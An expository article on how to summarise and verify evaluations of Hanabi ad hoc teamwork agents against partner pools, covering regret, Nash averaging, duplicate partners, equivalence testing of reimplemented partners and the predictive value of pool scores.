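|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bergh | 14.91 | 6.26 | 7.86 | 15.92 | 11.43 | 8.05 |
| Piers | 14.37 | 4.57 | 8.43 | 10.03 | 15.21 | 7.52 |
| Internal | 11.03 | 9.27 | 8.19 | 10.10 | 9.78 | 6.91 |

The agent that trained with Van den Bergh averages 1.14 points more than the one that trained with Internal. But its lowest score with a competent partner is 6.26, compared with 8.19 for the other agent. Someone who cares most about avoiding bad results would choose the agent that trained with Internal, despite its lower average.

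Part of that reversal comes from familiarity, since the low score of 6.26 is with the other agent's training partner. With the three competent partners that neither agent had trained with, the lowest scores are 7.86 and 8.19, a gap that could be due to chance. The agents' worst regrets are also close, at 7.79 and 7.46, both with Outer. These regrets use the highest score in the study with each partner as a stand-in for the best response's score.

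### Partners that everybody fails with

Those comparisons had to leave out Legal Random, because every agent's worst score across all seven partners is zero. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) explain why regret avoids this problem. If no agent can score with a partner, even the best response scores zero, so every agent has zero regret with that partner and the partner does not affect the comparison.

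In a mean, such a partner stays in and pulls every score down. The rule-based agents in the 2020 tests scored next to nothing with Flawed and Legal Random, so the seven-partner mean is almost exactly five sevenths of the mean over the other five:

| Tested agent | Mean over five competent partners | Five sevenths of that | Mean over all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piers | 16.06 | 11.47 | 11.50 |
| Outer | 14.27 | 10.19 | 10.20 |
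| Internal | 12.31 | 8.79 | 8.79 |
| Piers's lead over Internal | 3.75 | 2.68 | 2.71 |

A partner with whom every agent gets the same score shrinks the gaps between the agents' averages but doesn't change their order. Under strict scoring, it needn't make the comparison less reliable either, because scores that are nearly always zero add almost no random variation to the average. But an evaluator who plays the same number of games with each partner learns very little from two sevenths of those games.

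The average is misleading when read as a level of skill, because it also depends on which agents are in the pool. Removing Legal Random would raise Piers's mean from 11.50 to 13.41, and removing Flawed as well would raise it to 16.06, even though Piers would play the same way.

Whether a partner is informative also depends on the agent being tested. The agent that trained with Flawed averaged 1.51 points with it, far more than any rule-based agent did, but training with Legal Random brought no gain. This is a good reason to keep Flawed in a pool and drop Legal Random, as *JaxAHT* does.

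### Counting the same partner twice

Duplicate partners are more dangerous because they can change the winner. In the 2020 results, the agent that trained with Van den Bergh leads the one that trained with Piers by 8.05 to 7.52. Suppose that a pool designer adds two new partners that turn out to play just like Piers. The totals over nine partners are then:

- Trained with Van den Bergh: 56.38 + 2 × 11.43 = 79.24, an average of 8.80
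- Trained with Piers: 52.62 + 2 × 15.21 = 83.04, an average of 9.23

The order has reversed, although neither agent has changed and the pool contains no new behaviour. Even a single copy would tie the two agents at 8.48.

An average can easily give one kind of partner too much weight by accident. If the closely matched IGGI, Piers and Van den Bergh count as three versions of one partner, that partner has three sevenths of the weight in the original pool and three fifths among the competent partners.

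### Letting a game set the weights

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a remedy for duplicates called Nash averaging. It sets the weights by means of an imaginary game between two players. One chooses a mixture of agents and tries to get a high score, while the other chooses a mixture of tasks and tries to keep that score low. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing their own mixture. If there are several equilibria, the method takes the one that spreads the weight most evenly. An agent's Nash average is its mean score using the equilibrium weights on the tasks:

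Nash average of a = q₁ × s(a, task 1) + q₂ × s(a, task 2) + …

Adding a copy of a task gives the second player no new way to lower the score. The copies split the task's weight, and every agent's Nash average stays the same.

Balduzzi and colleagues use three agents and three tasks, plus a near-copy of task 3, to illustrate the problem. The last column shows the result of applying their method to the same scores.

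| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near-copy of task 3 | Mean of three | Mean of four | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 | 85.06 |
| Agent B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 | 85.00 |
| Agent C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.50 | 85.06 |

Adding the near-copy completely reverses the ranking by plain means. The Nash averages stay the same, because the equilibrium puts about 70% of the weight on task 1 and 30% on task 3 with or without the near-copy. The three agents are almost tied on these averages.

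But task 2 gets no weight, even though agent A beats agent C on it by 19 points. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticises Nash averaging because it may judge agents on a few tasks when far more data is available. The paper also objects that when a method ignores copies, users cannot give an important task more weight.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is adversarial and takes control away from the user. The weights also depend on which agents are tested, so adding an agent can change every agent's score. The scores need a common scale too, so for a set of Atari video games, the team rescaled the results on each game to run from 0 to 1.

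### From competition to cooperation

The paper has one version of Nash averaging for agents that compete with each other and another for agents that perform tasks. The competitive version requires one side's gain to be the other's loss, so it doesn't fit a game like Hanabi in which partners share a score. The task version fits if each partner counts as a task. The only conflict is then between the two imaginary players who choose the weights, and the protection against duplicates still applies in full.

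Partners that everybody fails with are a serious problem for Nash averaging. In the 2020 table of rule-based pairs, the player who wants low scores would put all the weight on Legal Random. Piers would win with a Nash average of 0.02 points, and scores with the other six partners would not count. Rescaling each partner's scores to run from 0 to 1 would be no better, because Piers's lucky 0.02 would become a perfect 1. Using regret instead of raw scores avoids this, provided the best-response estimates are good.

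*Deviation Ratings* (2025) goes further than the task version by offering ratings that ignore copies in games with any number of players, including cooperative games. In competitive two-player games, these ratings differ from Nash averages only by a constant. Whether ignoring copies is desirable depends on why they are there. A pool may contain three similar partners because a programmer reused some code, or because most people play that way. In the second case, ignoring the copies discards information about the target population.

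The adversarial reasoning is also harder to justify for cooperation. An opponent in a competition has a reason to pick the strategy that hurts an agent most, but people who want to cooperate don't choose their habits to make their teammate fail.

### When the mean is the right summary

If an evaluator knows how often each partner will turn up and every point is worth the same, the mean weighted by those frequencies is exactly the expected score in use. Suppose agents A and B from the earlier table will meet partner P5 in one game out of a thousand and the other four partners equally often. Agent B, which has the better worst case, would score 3 points more than A in the game with P5, but an average of 5.5 points fewer in each of the other 999.

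A literal worst case can also depend on a partner that nobody will meet. Knott and colleagues point out that an Overcooked partner completely free to cause trouble could block the delivery counter for the whole game, so every agent would score zero.

Villin and colleagues used exact calculations in a small game to measure the performance lost to this kind of caution. Two players choose to cooperate or defect in each of three rounds. They get 4 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. The game isn't purely cooperative, but the pool is of a familiar kind. It has nine hand-written partners, including one that always defects. The team trained one policy for each summary and scored all the policies with the same partners.

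| Training goal | Average | Worst partner | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Best worst-partner score | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Smallest worst regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| None (random play) | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 |

No policy can get more than 3 points from a partner that always defects. The policy trained for the worst case secures those 3 points by defecting most of the time, and it never learns how to play with a cooperative partner. Its worst regret is higher than random play's. Two copies that always defect get 3 points each instead of the 12 they could have had, which accounts for the regret of 9. Training for the smallest regret gives a much better compromise, with an average only 0.31 below the highest.

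One argument for using the worst-partner score is that it can carry over to partners outside the pool. Villin and colleagues prove that if every new partner's action probabilities are within a distance ε of some training partner's, this score can fall by at most ε × T² × r ÷ 2, where T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward per step. The average has no similar guarantee, since all the new partners could resemble the worst training partner. But the guarantee is very weak. In the three-round game, with the study's ε of 0.5, it allows a score of 3 to fall by 11.25 points. It is even weaker for longer games, because the number of steps is squared.

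The team also tested the approach in a version of Overcooked. With unseen partners, agents trained for the worst case averaged 195.7 points, compared with 151.4 for agents trained with all partners equally often. They also averaged more with the training partners, 266.9 to 209.7, which is better than the theory would suggest. Equal training directly optimizes that average, so it should have scored higher there if it had finished learning. The result is good evidence that concentrating on difficult partners helps an agent learn, but little evidence about which summary a test should report.

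*ROTATE* also uses regret for training, repeatedly creating the teammate with which the current agent's regret is highest. It considers only competent teammates, which excludes partners like the one blocking the counter. *JaxAHT* found it to be one of the three strongest methods in its benchmark, which still ranks methods by a mean, though none was best on every task.

The mean is a poor guide when points are not all worth the same. Villin and colleagues give the example of surgery, where avoiding results below some threshold matters more than improving good ones. An evaluator who knows the frequencies can still average the share of games that fall below the threshold instead of the points.

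When partner frequencies are unknown and no threshold has been agreed, it is most useful to publish every agent's score with every partner. Readers can then apply their own weights, leave out partners that nobody can score with, and look for failures. They can also catch mistakes, such as one in the 2020 table of rule-based pairs. It lists IGGI's average as 11.20, just ahead of Van den Bergh's 11.17, but IGGI's seven scores in the same row average 11.01, which puts it behind Van den Bergh.

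## Does matching published scores show that a pool is correct?

Researchers who rewrite a pool of partners in new software can also use published scores to check their copies, treating a close match between the averages as proof that the copy is correct. Researchers have checked copies of the Hanabi partners this way three times, in 2017, 2018 and 2020. Each time they went on to use their copies, although some of the scores differed from the published ones by more than chance can easily explain.

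### The first copies, in 2017

Three of the seven partners, Internal, Outer and Van den Bergh, were copies of other researchers' agents from the start. Walton-Rivers and colleagues repeated the original self-play experiments with their own versions.

| Agent | Players | Games | Published score | 2017 copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 2 | 100 | 10.97 | 10.12 | −0.85 |
| Outer | 2 | 100 | 14.53 | 13.83 | −0.70 |
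| Van den Bergh | 3 | 10,000 | 15.4 | 16.95 | +1.55 |

They described the results for Internal and Outer as similar to the originals. The published standard deviations (SD) make it possible to check this. For two independent averages, the standard error of the difference is

√(SD₁² ÷ n₁ + SD₂² ÷ n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of games. For Internal, this is √(1.98² ÷ 100 + 1.94² ÷ 100) = 0.28, so the gap of 0.85 is about 3.1 standard errors. For Outer, the gap is 2.2 standard errors. If the copies were exact, gaps this large would occur about 0.2% and 3% of the time.

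The Van den Bergh figures come without standard deviations, but Hanabi scores run from 0 to 25, so the standard deviation can't exceed 12.5. Even at that maximum, the standard error of the difference would be 0.18, and the gap of 1.55 would be almost nine times that.

The original paper, *Aspects of the Cooperative Card Game Hanabi* by van den Bergh, Hommelberg and colleagues, offers a clue to the cause. It compares four rules for choosing a hint. The best agent, which scored 15.4, hints at a playable card if it sees one and otherwise gives the hint that covers the most cards. The 2017 copy adds a step between these two, hinting at a useless card. A different hint rule in the original paper uses this order, and the agent with that rule scored only 12.7. The copy's score was therefore about 4.3 points too high compared with the original agent it most resembles.

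The rules also differed. In the version that van den Bergh and colleagues describe, a player may hint that a teammate has no green cards, and completing a stack doesn't earn a hint token. Walton-Rivers and colleagues forbid such hints and award the token. The original study also used strict scoring and the 2017 study lenient scoring, but this can't explain the gap, because both versions of the agent play only safe cards once a single life is left, so a team of copies never loses its last life.

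### Six agents and 11,200 games each

In 2018, Canaan and colleagues rebuilt all seven partners before using them to evolve new agents. They tested six of them with the full pool and compared the results with the 2017 averages. The seventh, Internal, had no published average because it had served only as a partner in 2017.

The last column of the table shows the difference divided by its standard error, which combines the standard errors from the two papers. For Outer, both are 0.05, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071, and the difference of 0.50 is about 7.1 standard errors.

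| Agent | 2017 | 2018 | Difference | Standard error of difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGGI | 10.96 | 10.98 | +0.02 | 0.085 | 0.2 |
| Piers | 11.18 | 11.28 | +0.10 | 0.085 | 1.2 |
| Legal Random | 4.59 | 4.52 | −0.07 | 0.057 | −1.2 |
| Van den Bergh | 10.88 | 11.02 | +0.14 | 0.085 | 1.6 |
| Outer | 10.20 | 9.70 | −0.50 | 0.071 | −7.1 |
| Flawed | 5.02 | 4.46 | −0.56 | 0.057 | −9.9 |

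Canaan and colleagues concluded that their version of the pool was valid because its scores were generally close to the published ones. Four of the six agents' scores match within sampling error. The scores for Outer and Flawed clearly don't, and the paper doesn't explain why. These gaps are surprising because the team used the competition organisers' Java software, which already included most of the rules.

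The ratios assume that all 11,200 games in each experiment were independent, which was not true in 2017. Each agent played each of the 200 deals 56 times, with different partners and team sizes. A deal in which the 1s are at the bottom of the deck lowers all 56 scores together. If scores from the same deal have a correlation of ρ, the true variance of the average is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor of

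1 + (56 − 1) × ρ.

Outer's ratio would fall from 7.1 to 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, if this factor were about 13 in both experiments, which requires a correlation of 0.22. Reducing Flawed's ratio to the same threshold would require a correlation of 0.45. A correlation of 0.22 is conceivable, but 0.45 is hard to believe for Flawed, whose results depend so much on its own random hints.

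The simple formula also has a flaw that makes the standard error too large. A standard error of 0.06 over 11,200 games implies a standard deviation of about 6.3 points, and much of this comes from mixing good partners with terrible ones. Both experiments used the same mix, so that part of the variation shouldn't count as sampling error. The gap for Flawed is almost certainly real, and the gap for Outer probably is.

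### When the copying error is as large as the discovery

Canaan and colleagues reported that their best evolved agent beat Piers's 2017 score by 0.47 points, which is less than the unexplained gaps for Outer and Flawed. Comparing scores from two versions of a pool can't show whether a higher score comes from a better agent or a changed pool.

The evolved agent's gain over the team's own score for Piers, 11.28, is 0.37, which is still nearly six standard errors. The evolved agent is therefore better than Piers with the 2018 partners, regardless of how closely those partners match the originals.

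A close match in the overall average, as with Piers and IGGI, is also a weak test of whether each partner is correct, because each partner takes part in only a seventh of a tested agent's games. If the new Outer, as a partner, lowered every teammate's score by 0.5 points in their games together, Piers's average would fall by only 0.07, which is less than one standard error of the difference. A second faulty partner that was slightly too good could cancel even that.

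### From Java to Python

In 2020, Canaan and colleagues rewrote the partners again, this time in Python, to use them with learning agents. They compared the two versions in two-player self-play under strict scoring, with 1,000 games for each agent. Each average has a standard error of at most 0.16, so the standard error of a difference between two averages is at most 0.23.

| Agent | Java | Python | Difference |
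|---|---|---|---|
| IGGI | 15.77 | 15.76 | −0.01 |
| Piers | 17.31 | 17.06 | −0.25 |
| Outer | 14.56 | 13.78 | −0.78 |
| Internal | 11.17 | 10.01 | −1.16 |
| Van den Bergh | 13.39 | 16.12 | +2.73 |
| Legal Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flawed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The paper gives the Python agents' self-play scores a second time in the table of all pairings, which also allows a direct check on how much luck affects the scores. The two sets differ by at most 0.19 points, while the Java and Python versions of the Van den Bergh agent differ by about fourteen times that.

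This gap disappeared in three-player games, the team size the agent's designers had tuned it for. The 2017 results show a similar pattern. With the pool, the Java version averaged 10.55 points in two-player games and 11.76 in three-player games, whereas Piers and IGGI both did slightly better with two players. The Java version may therefore handle two-player games in some unusual way that the Python version doesn't.

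Canaan and colleagues name several possible causes of the discrepancies in general, although they don't trace any gap to one of them:

- **Negative information.** Some rules use what a hint reveals about the cards it doesn't point to, and others ignore it. A version of Flawed that ignores it might gamble at the start of a game on a card that a hint has shown not to be a 1.
- **Visible cards.** Rules differ in whether they count the discard pile and the other players' hands.
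- **Ties.** Several hints may satisfy the same rule. Some rules choose at random, some consider what the teammate already knows, and some prefer colours to ranks or the reverse.
- **The game software.** The Java and Python environments may themselves differ in small ways.

The team judged the Python partners good enough to serve as simple, reasonably competent partners for learning agents. That standard is sensible for an experiment run entirely in Python, but it would not justify comparing scores from the Python pool with scores from the Java pool. If the new Van den Bergh agent were 2.73 points better with every teammate, that alone would raise a seven-partner average by 0.39, slightly more than the whole improvement from 2018.

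### The same average from different play

Some of the matches in the 2020 comparison are very weak evidence that the agents were copied correctly. Legal Random and Flawed both score 0.00 in both languages, as almost any reckless program would under strict scoring, so a copy of Flawed that actually played like Legal Random would still match.

Competent agents can also match a score by accident. In the Python table of all pairings, IGGI averages 15.87 in self-play and the Van den Bergh agent averages 16.06, a difference within sampling error. Yet IGGI plays only safe cards, while Van den Bergh will play a card with a 60% chance of being playable. The difference shows when they play with other partners. Internal averages 12.48 with IGGI and 13.39 with Van den Bergh, whereas Outer does slightly better with IGGI.

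Two agents can have the same distribution of self-play scores and still fail completely to cooperate with each other. For example, one agent might use a hint of "yellow" to mean "play your second card", while an otherwise identical copy uses "blue" for this. The deck has the same cards in every colour, so both agents would have the same distribution of scores in self-play, but they would constantly misunderstand each other if they played together.

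Checking several measures lowers the risk of being misled, as a case from social science shows. *Making Models Match* (Wilensky and Rand, 2007) describes an attempt to copy a simple simulation of ethnocentrism, in which agents of four colours decide whether to help neighbours of their own colour and of other colours. The table compares ten runs of the original with ten runs of the first copy.

| Measure | Original | Copy | t statistic |
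|---|---|---|---|
| Actions consistent with ethnocentrism | 88.47% | 88.09% | 0.6 |
| Cooperative actions | 74.15% | 79.65% | −6.4 |
| Agents with the ethnocentric strategy | 76.31% | 69.14% | 4.1 |

If the researchers had measured only the first quantity, they would have concluded that the copy matched the original. The failure surprised them because the model was so simple. They first suspected the timing of decisions, since agents in the original decided one after another whether to help, while each pair in the copy decided simultaneously. Rand changed the copy to work like the original, but its results stayed the same. The two researchers then proved that this difference could not affect the outcome.

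### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that two averages are equal and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. With too little data, the test can't reject it. Suppose Walton-Rivers and colleagues and Osawa had each played 25 games with Internal instead of 100, and the averages and standard deviations had stayed the same. The standard error would have doubled to 0.55 and the gap of 0.85 would have been only 1.5 standard errors, so the copy would have passed.

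Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, noticed that a test that starts by assuming two models are equivalent rewards researchers for collecting less data. They suggested starting from the assumption that the models differ by more than a stated amount, then testing whether the data rule this out. With this test, more data make it easier to show that a good copy matches the original to within that amount.

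The usual form of such a test works as follows:

1. Before running any games, choose a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter for the intended use.
2. Test whether the data rule out a difference above the margin in one direction, and then do the same for the other direction.
3. Declare the averages equivalent only if the data rule out both.

Running each test at a 5% error rate is equivalent to calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking that it lies entirely within the margin. The interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.

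Suppose the 2018 team had chosen a margin of 0.2 points because it hoped to detect improvements of about 0.4 and could tolerate an error half that size. For IGGI, the interval is 0.02 ± 1.645 × 0.085, or −0.12 to 0.16. Both ends are within the margin, so IGGI passes. The results for all six agents are below.

| Agent | Difference | 90% interval | Result with a margin of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGGI | +0.02 | −0.12 to 0.16 | equivalent |
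| Legal Random | −0.07 | −0.16 to 0.02 | equivalent |
| Piers | +0.10 | −0.04 to 0.24 | undecided |
| Van den Bergh | +0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 | undecided |
| Outer | −0.50 | −0.62 to −0.38 | different |
| Flawed | −0.56 | −0.65 to −0.47 | different |

The ordinary test found no significant difference for four of the agents, but only two of them, IGGI and Legal Random, pass this one. For Piers and Van den Bergh, the data are consistent with both a perfect copy and an error larger than the margin. If games with the same deal are strongly correlated, the intervals should be wider, and IGGI and Legal Random might fail as well.

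Piers and Van den Bergh would have passed with a margin of 0.3. Anyone who chooses the margin after seeing the results, as was done in this example, can get almost any verdict, so the margin has to be chosen beforehand.

More games with the copy can't reduce the standard error of the 2017 average for Piers, which is 0.06. Even if the copy's average were known exactly, the interval would extend about 0.10 points either side of the difference. Narrowing it further would mean running the original program again, and that is possible here because Walton-Rivers and Williams published their code.

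An equivalence test also covers only the quantity tested. The 2018 scores for IGGI are equivalent as averages over seven partners, but two errors that cancel each other out would produce the same result.

### Three levels of agreement

Axtell and colleagues had a practical reason to think about equivalence. They were trying to make Sugarscape, a large simulation of an artificial society, reproduce the results of a much simpler model of how culture spreads. In the simple model, villages on a grid copy cultural traits from similar neighbours until no more change is possible, and the main result is the number of distinct cultural regions that remain. The team distinguished three levels of agreement:

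- **Numerical identity:** both models produce exactly the same numbers.
- **Distributional equivalence:** the models produce distributions of results that statistical tests can't tell apart.
- **Relational equivalence:** the results have the same internal relationships, such as one quantity rising whenever another does.

They aimed for the second level and at first reached it in eleven of twelve comparisons. The exception was a grid of 20 × 20 villages, where the original left an average of 16.25 regions and the Sugarscape version left 9.23. The number of regions still rose and then fell as the grid grew, which was the relationship that interested them most.

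The cause was a detail that the team had noticed and dismissed as unimportant. The original picked a village at random for every step, so some villages acted several times before others acted once. Sugarscape went through all the villages in random order before starting again. After Axtell and colleagues changed this, no comparison showed a significant difference. Tie-breaking in a Hanabi partner is a similar detail.

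For a partner agent, identity means that the original and the copy choose the same action whenever they have the same information and random numbers. Distributional equivalence means that they choose each action with the same probability, so any teammate would get the same distribution of scores with either one. The three Hanabi comparisons establish neither, since they covered only averages.

The two pools would be relationally equivalent if tested agents ranked in the same order with both. This is mostly true of the 2018 copy. Piers comes first in both years, and the four competent agents stay far ahead of the other two. But Flawed beat Legal Random by 0.43 points in 2017, more than seven standard errors, and trailed it by 0.06 in 2018. The 2018 results therefore did not reproduce the finding that Flawed plays slightly better than chance.

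The level of equivalence a researcher needs depends on the claim. Someone who wants to add a new agent to a published table needs distributional equivalence, because a pool that is half a point easier would inflate the new agent's score relative to the published ones. Relational equivalence is enough for someone who tests every agent with the copy and wants to know whether the original pool would have ranked them in the same order. A researcher who makes no claim about the original pool doesn't need the copy to match it, but should describe the copy as a new pool.

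### An order for the checks

It makes more sense to start with checks that locate an error directly than with average scores, because a mismatch in average scores shows that something is wrong but not where.

1. **Compare the rules.** Write down everything that the two programs do, including how they break ties, whether they use negative information and what they do if no rule applies. Do the same for the game, down to whether finishing a stack earns a token. This check alone would have revealed the extra hint step in the 2017 copy of the Van den Bergh agent.
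2. **Compare actions in fixed situations.** Give both programs the same game state and see what each does.
3. **Compare every pairing.** Play each partner with every other and with itself, and compare the whole table of scores instead of one average per agent.
4. **Compare the distributions of scores.** Look at how often each team loses all its lives and how widely its other scores vary.

The second check is the most powerful for partners that don't choose at random, because a single mismatch proves that the programs differ. The states should include awkward cases, such as a card exactly at a threshold, an empty deck or two equally good hints. The turn worked through earlier, in which Piers rated its 2 at 5/9, would expose a copy that ignored the partner's hand.

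Ordinary states matter too, and they should come from games with many different teammates, because a strange partner creates situations that rarely arise in self-play. If two programs disagree in 1% of states, the chance of finding no disagreement in 300 randomly chosen states is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At a 1% disagreement rate, a partner that takes 30 turns in a game would act differently at least once in about a quarter of games.

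An evaluator can check partners that choose at random by calling each program many times in the same state and comparing how often it takes each action. This can reveal differences between programs that fit the same description. Walton-Rivers and colleagues define Flawed's random hint as "a random fact about any card" in the next player's hand. Suppose the hand contains four colours and two ranks. A program that picks a card and then chooses colour or rank with equal probability will name a colour half the time, while one that chooses among the six possible hints with equal probability will name a colour two thirds of the time. A few hundred calls are enough to tell these programs apart.

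The table of pairings shows whether small differences in behaviour affect cooperation. Seven partners make 28 pairings, including self-play, so one or two would probably differ at the 5% level by chance even with perfect copies. The 2020 paper publishes all 28 for the Python agents but compares the agents with their Java versions only in self-play. The best test is to pair the original with its own copy, because only this pairing would catch the swapped meanings of "yellow" and "blue". It requires software that lets the two programs play in the same game.

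Distributions come last because they require the most data and help least in identifying the cause. But they can show differences that are hidden by an average. For example, a partner that always leads to 15 points has the same average as one that leads to 20 points in three quarters of games and zero in the rest. In 2017, the standard deviations for Internal and Outer almost exactly matched Osawa's, which suggests that the scores shifted downwards without changing much in spread.

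This doesn't have to take very long. Axtell and Axelrod together spent about 60 hours on their comparison, including extra experiments, and the programs they compared differed much more than two versions of a rule list do.

### Running the original code again

The surest way to avoid copying errors is to run the original programs instead of rewriting them. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. In that tournament, which Robert Axelrod reported in 1980, 63 programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Whatever the opponent does in a round, a player scores more by defecting, but both players score more if both cooperate than if both defect. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

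Each prisoner's dilemma program's result is its average over a fixed collection of other programs, as in a test with a Hanabi pool, although the prisoner's dilemma is not a team game with a shared score.

The final code that ran the tournament is lost, but the 63 strategies survive in a Fortran file on a university website. Knight and colleagues changed only what modern compilers required and wrote an interface that let new software call the original functions. For several strategies, this code is the only description, so nobody could have rewritten them from a published account.

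They still had to reconstruct some of the setup. Axelrod wrote that each pair played five games but listed only four lengths: 63, 77, 151 and 308 moves. He also gave the average as 151, so the missing length must be 5 × 151 − (63 + 77 + 151 + 308) = 156. The file has also been altered, since comments in it record edits from 1993.

Axelrod ran his tournament once, but some strategies make random choices, so Knight and colleagues ran it 25,000 times. Tit for Tat, the original winner, had the highest average score and won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won 31%. Tit for Tat was therefore the most likely winner, but different random numbers could easily have produced another.

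Forty of the 63 strategies changed rank, mostly by one to three places. Danny Champion's strategy had the largest change near the top, falling from second to twelfth. The researchers found a bug in its code that could carry the count of an opponent's cooperations over from one match to the next, and they used a corrected version. It isn't clear whether the bug affected the original tournament. A new version written from Axelrod's description also ranked much lower than second. The lost tournament code may have contained a different version of the strategy.

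Because of the bug, even the original code doesn't determine what counts as a correct copy. A copy can keep the bug and match the surviving file, or remove it and probably come closer to what Champion intended. Researchers who find a mistake in a partner pool they are reusing face the same choice, and they need to report which version they used.

### The same programs among different entrants

Once Knight and colleagues had the original strategies running again, they added strategies from a modern library of 209 others, first one at a time and then in every possible combination of two, three and four. Tit for Tat came first in 85% of the line-ups with one added strategy, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. When they added only one, an original entrant always won. The 63% above isn't directly comparable with these figures because it comes from repeated runs of a single line-up,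 where results vary by chance.

The result changed when all 209 joined at once. The top fifteen places went to strategies from the library, most of which a computer had optimised by trial and error, even though none of the fifteen could have won Axelrod's tournament if added alone. Borufsen's program was the best of the original entrants, in sixteenth place, so Tit for Tat finished lower.

Noise also changed the ranking. When each move had a 1% chance of being flipped, several strategies that had originally ranked in the middle moved to the top, and Borufsen's program, in tenth place, finished ahead of Tit for Tat. Knight and colleagues point out that this comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have added ways to recover from errors if the rules had included noise.

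Axelrod's field was unusually favorable to Tit for Tat. Programs in the reproduced tournament cooperated on 75% of moves on average, partly because the entrants knew that Tit for Tat had won the first tournament and many designed their programs to resemble it or work well with it. The reproduction confirms that Tit for Tat does best in that field, but it also shows that this result depends on which other programs are in the field. Copying the 63 programs accurately could not have revealed that alone.

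### Fidelity and relevance

Wilensky and Rand distinguish verification, which is checking whether a program does what its description says, from validation, which is checking whether the program corresponds to something in the real world. Checking a copied partner pool is a form of verification. It can show that the copy is faithful to the old pool, but finding out whether that pool is relevant to new partners requires validation.

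An agent can be a faithful copy without being a good stand-in for an unknown partner, and vice versa. The Python version of the Van den Bergh agent is an unfaithful copy in two-player games, but it may be no worse than the Java version in that role. An exact copy of the Flawed agent would reproduce the original's gambling and random hints, but this would not make such partners any more common. Even if all seven copies passed every check, a researcher could only use them to work out what score a new agent would have received in the 2017 experiment. Someone would still have to test the agent with partners from outside the pool to find out whether that score predicts performance with other partners.

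## Do pool scores predict results with unseen artificial partners?

The 2018 Hanabi competition gave researchers an early chance to test whether an agent's scores with a pool of partners predict its scores with unknown ones. Canaan and colleagues had evolved an agent with the seven rule-based partners from 2017, and they reported its average score with those partners before they knew which partners it would play with in the competition.

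### The 2018 competition

In the mixed track, Walton-Rivers and colleagues paired each entry with seven undisclosed partners. In each game, all of the entry's teammates were copies of one partner. Each entry played 250 deals with each partner at each team size from two to five, for a total of 250 × 4 × 7 = 7,000 games under lenient scoring. In the mirror track, each entry played 1,000 games with copies of itself. The organisers restarted every agent before each game, so no agent could use what it had learned about a partner in earlier games.

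Five of the secret partners came from the 2017 pool: IGGI, Internal, Van den Bergh, Piers and Flawed. Two new agents, Evolved and Handcrafted, replaced Outer and Legal Random. Evolved was a competent rule list that the organisers bred from their own library of rules. Handcrafted used a rule written for the "finesse", an advanced human technique, to choose which cards to play. The organisers included it as an extreme case, and it does very badly even with copies of itself.

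The table compares the results with the earlier scores from Canaan and colleagues. A dash marks a figure that neither competition paper gives.

| Entry | With the 2017 pool | Mixed track | Earlier self-play | Mirror track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman's tree search | – | 13.24 | – | 20.57 |
| Evolved rule list | 11.65 | 12.85 | 19.32 | 17.52 |
| Random moves | 4.52 | 5.12 | – | 1.27 |

The forecast was 1.20 points too low for the evolved entry and 0.60 too low for the random entry. Underestimates are unsurprising here, because a competent partner had replaced one that moves at random. The pool scores also ranked the two entries correctly, but almost any pool would rank a competent agent above a random one.

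This is weak evidence that pool scores predict results with unseen partners. The evolved entry had trained with five of the seven partners, so only two sevenths of its games were with new ones, and even those used rules from the same software. The winner also benefited from the overlap, because it tried to identify each partner by comparing its moves with the policies published with the software. However, most of its lead over the evolved entry came from games with the two new partners.

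It is also weak evidence against the pool, because there were only two serious entries and only one had a published forecast. Showing that the pool ranks entries correctly or incorrectly would require pool scores for both, and even then a random guess would get the order right half the time.

A further problem is that the evolved entry's self-play score fell from 19.32 to 17.52 in the mirror track, where an agent plays with its own copy and so never meets an unfamiliar partner. Chance can't explain a drop of 1.8 points. The earlier standard error of 0.02 over 8,000 games implies a standard deviation of about two points per game. Even if the four games on each deal always rose and fell together, leaving only 250 independent results, the standard error would be about 2 ÷ √250 = 0.13.

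Neither paper reports whether the agent or the game software had changed. The team may have entered the same rule list in both tracks, since Walton-Rivers and colleagues describe the entry as one fixed policy. A list evolved for mixed play would probably do worse with copies of itself. Alternatively, the agent may sometimes have exceeded the limit of 40 milliseconds per move, which ended the game with the score as it stood. The drop was between 1.6 and 2.0 points at every team size, so the cause was not confined to large or small teams.

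Whatever the cause was, it may also have lowered the mixed score. If so, changing partners made a difference of more than the 1.20 points reported. Using a competition to test a forecast therefore requires running the identical program, on the same software, with both the old partners and the new ones.

### Learning agents with the same seven partners

Canaan and colleagues kept the software constant in their 2020 experiments. They used two-player games and strict scoring, so the scores are not comparable with those from the competition.

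The Rainbow agent that trained with all seven rule-based partners played with a randomly chosen one in each game. It averaged 10.38 points with them, not far below Piers's 11.50. (The paper's text gives 9.78, but the seven scores in its table average 10.38.) With a copy of itself, which was not one of its training partners, it averaged only 5.62, while Piers averaged 16.92 with its own copy.

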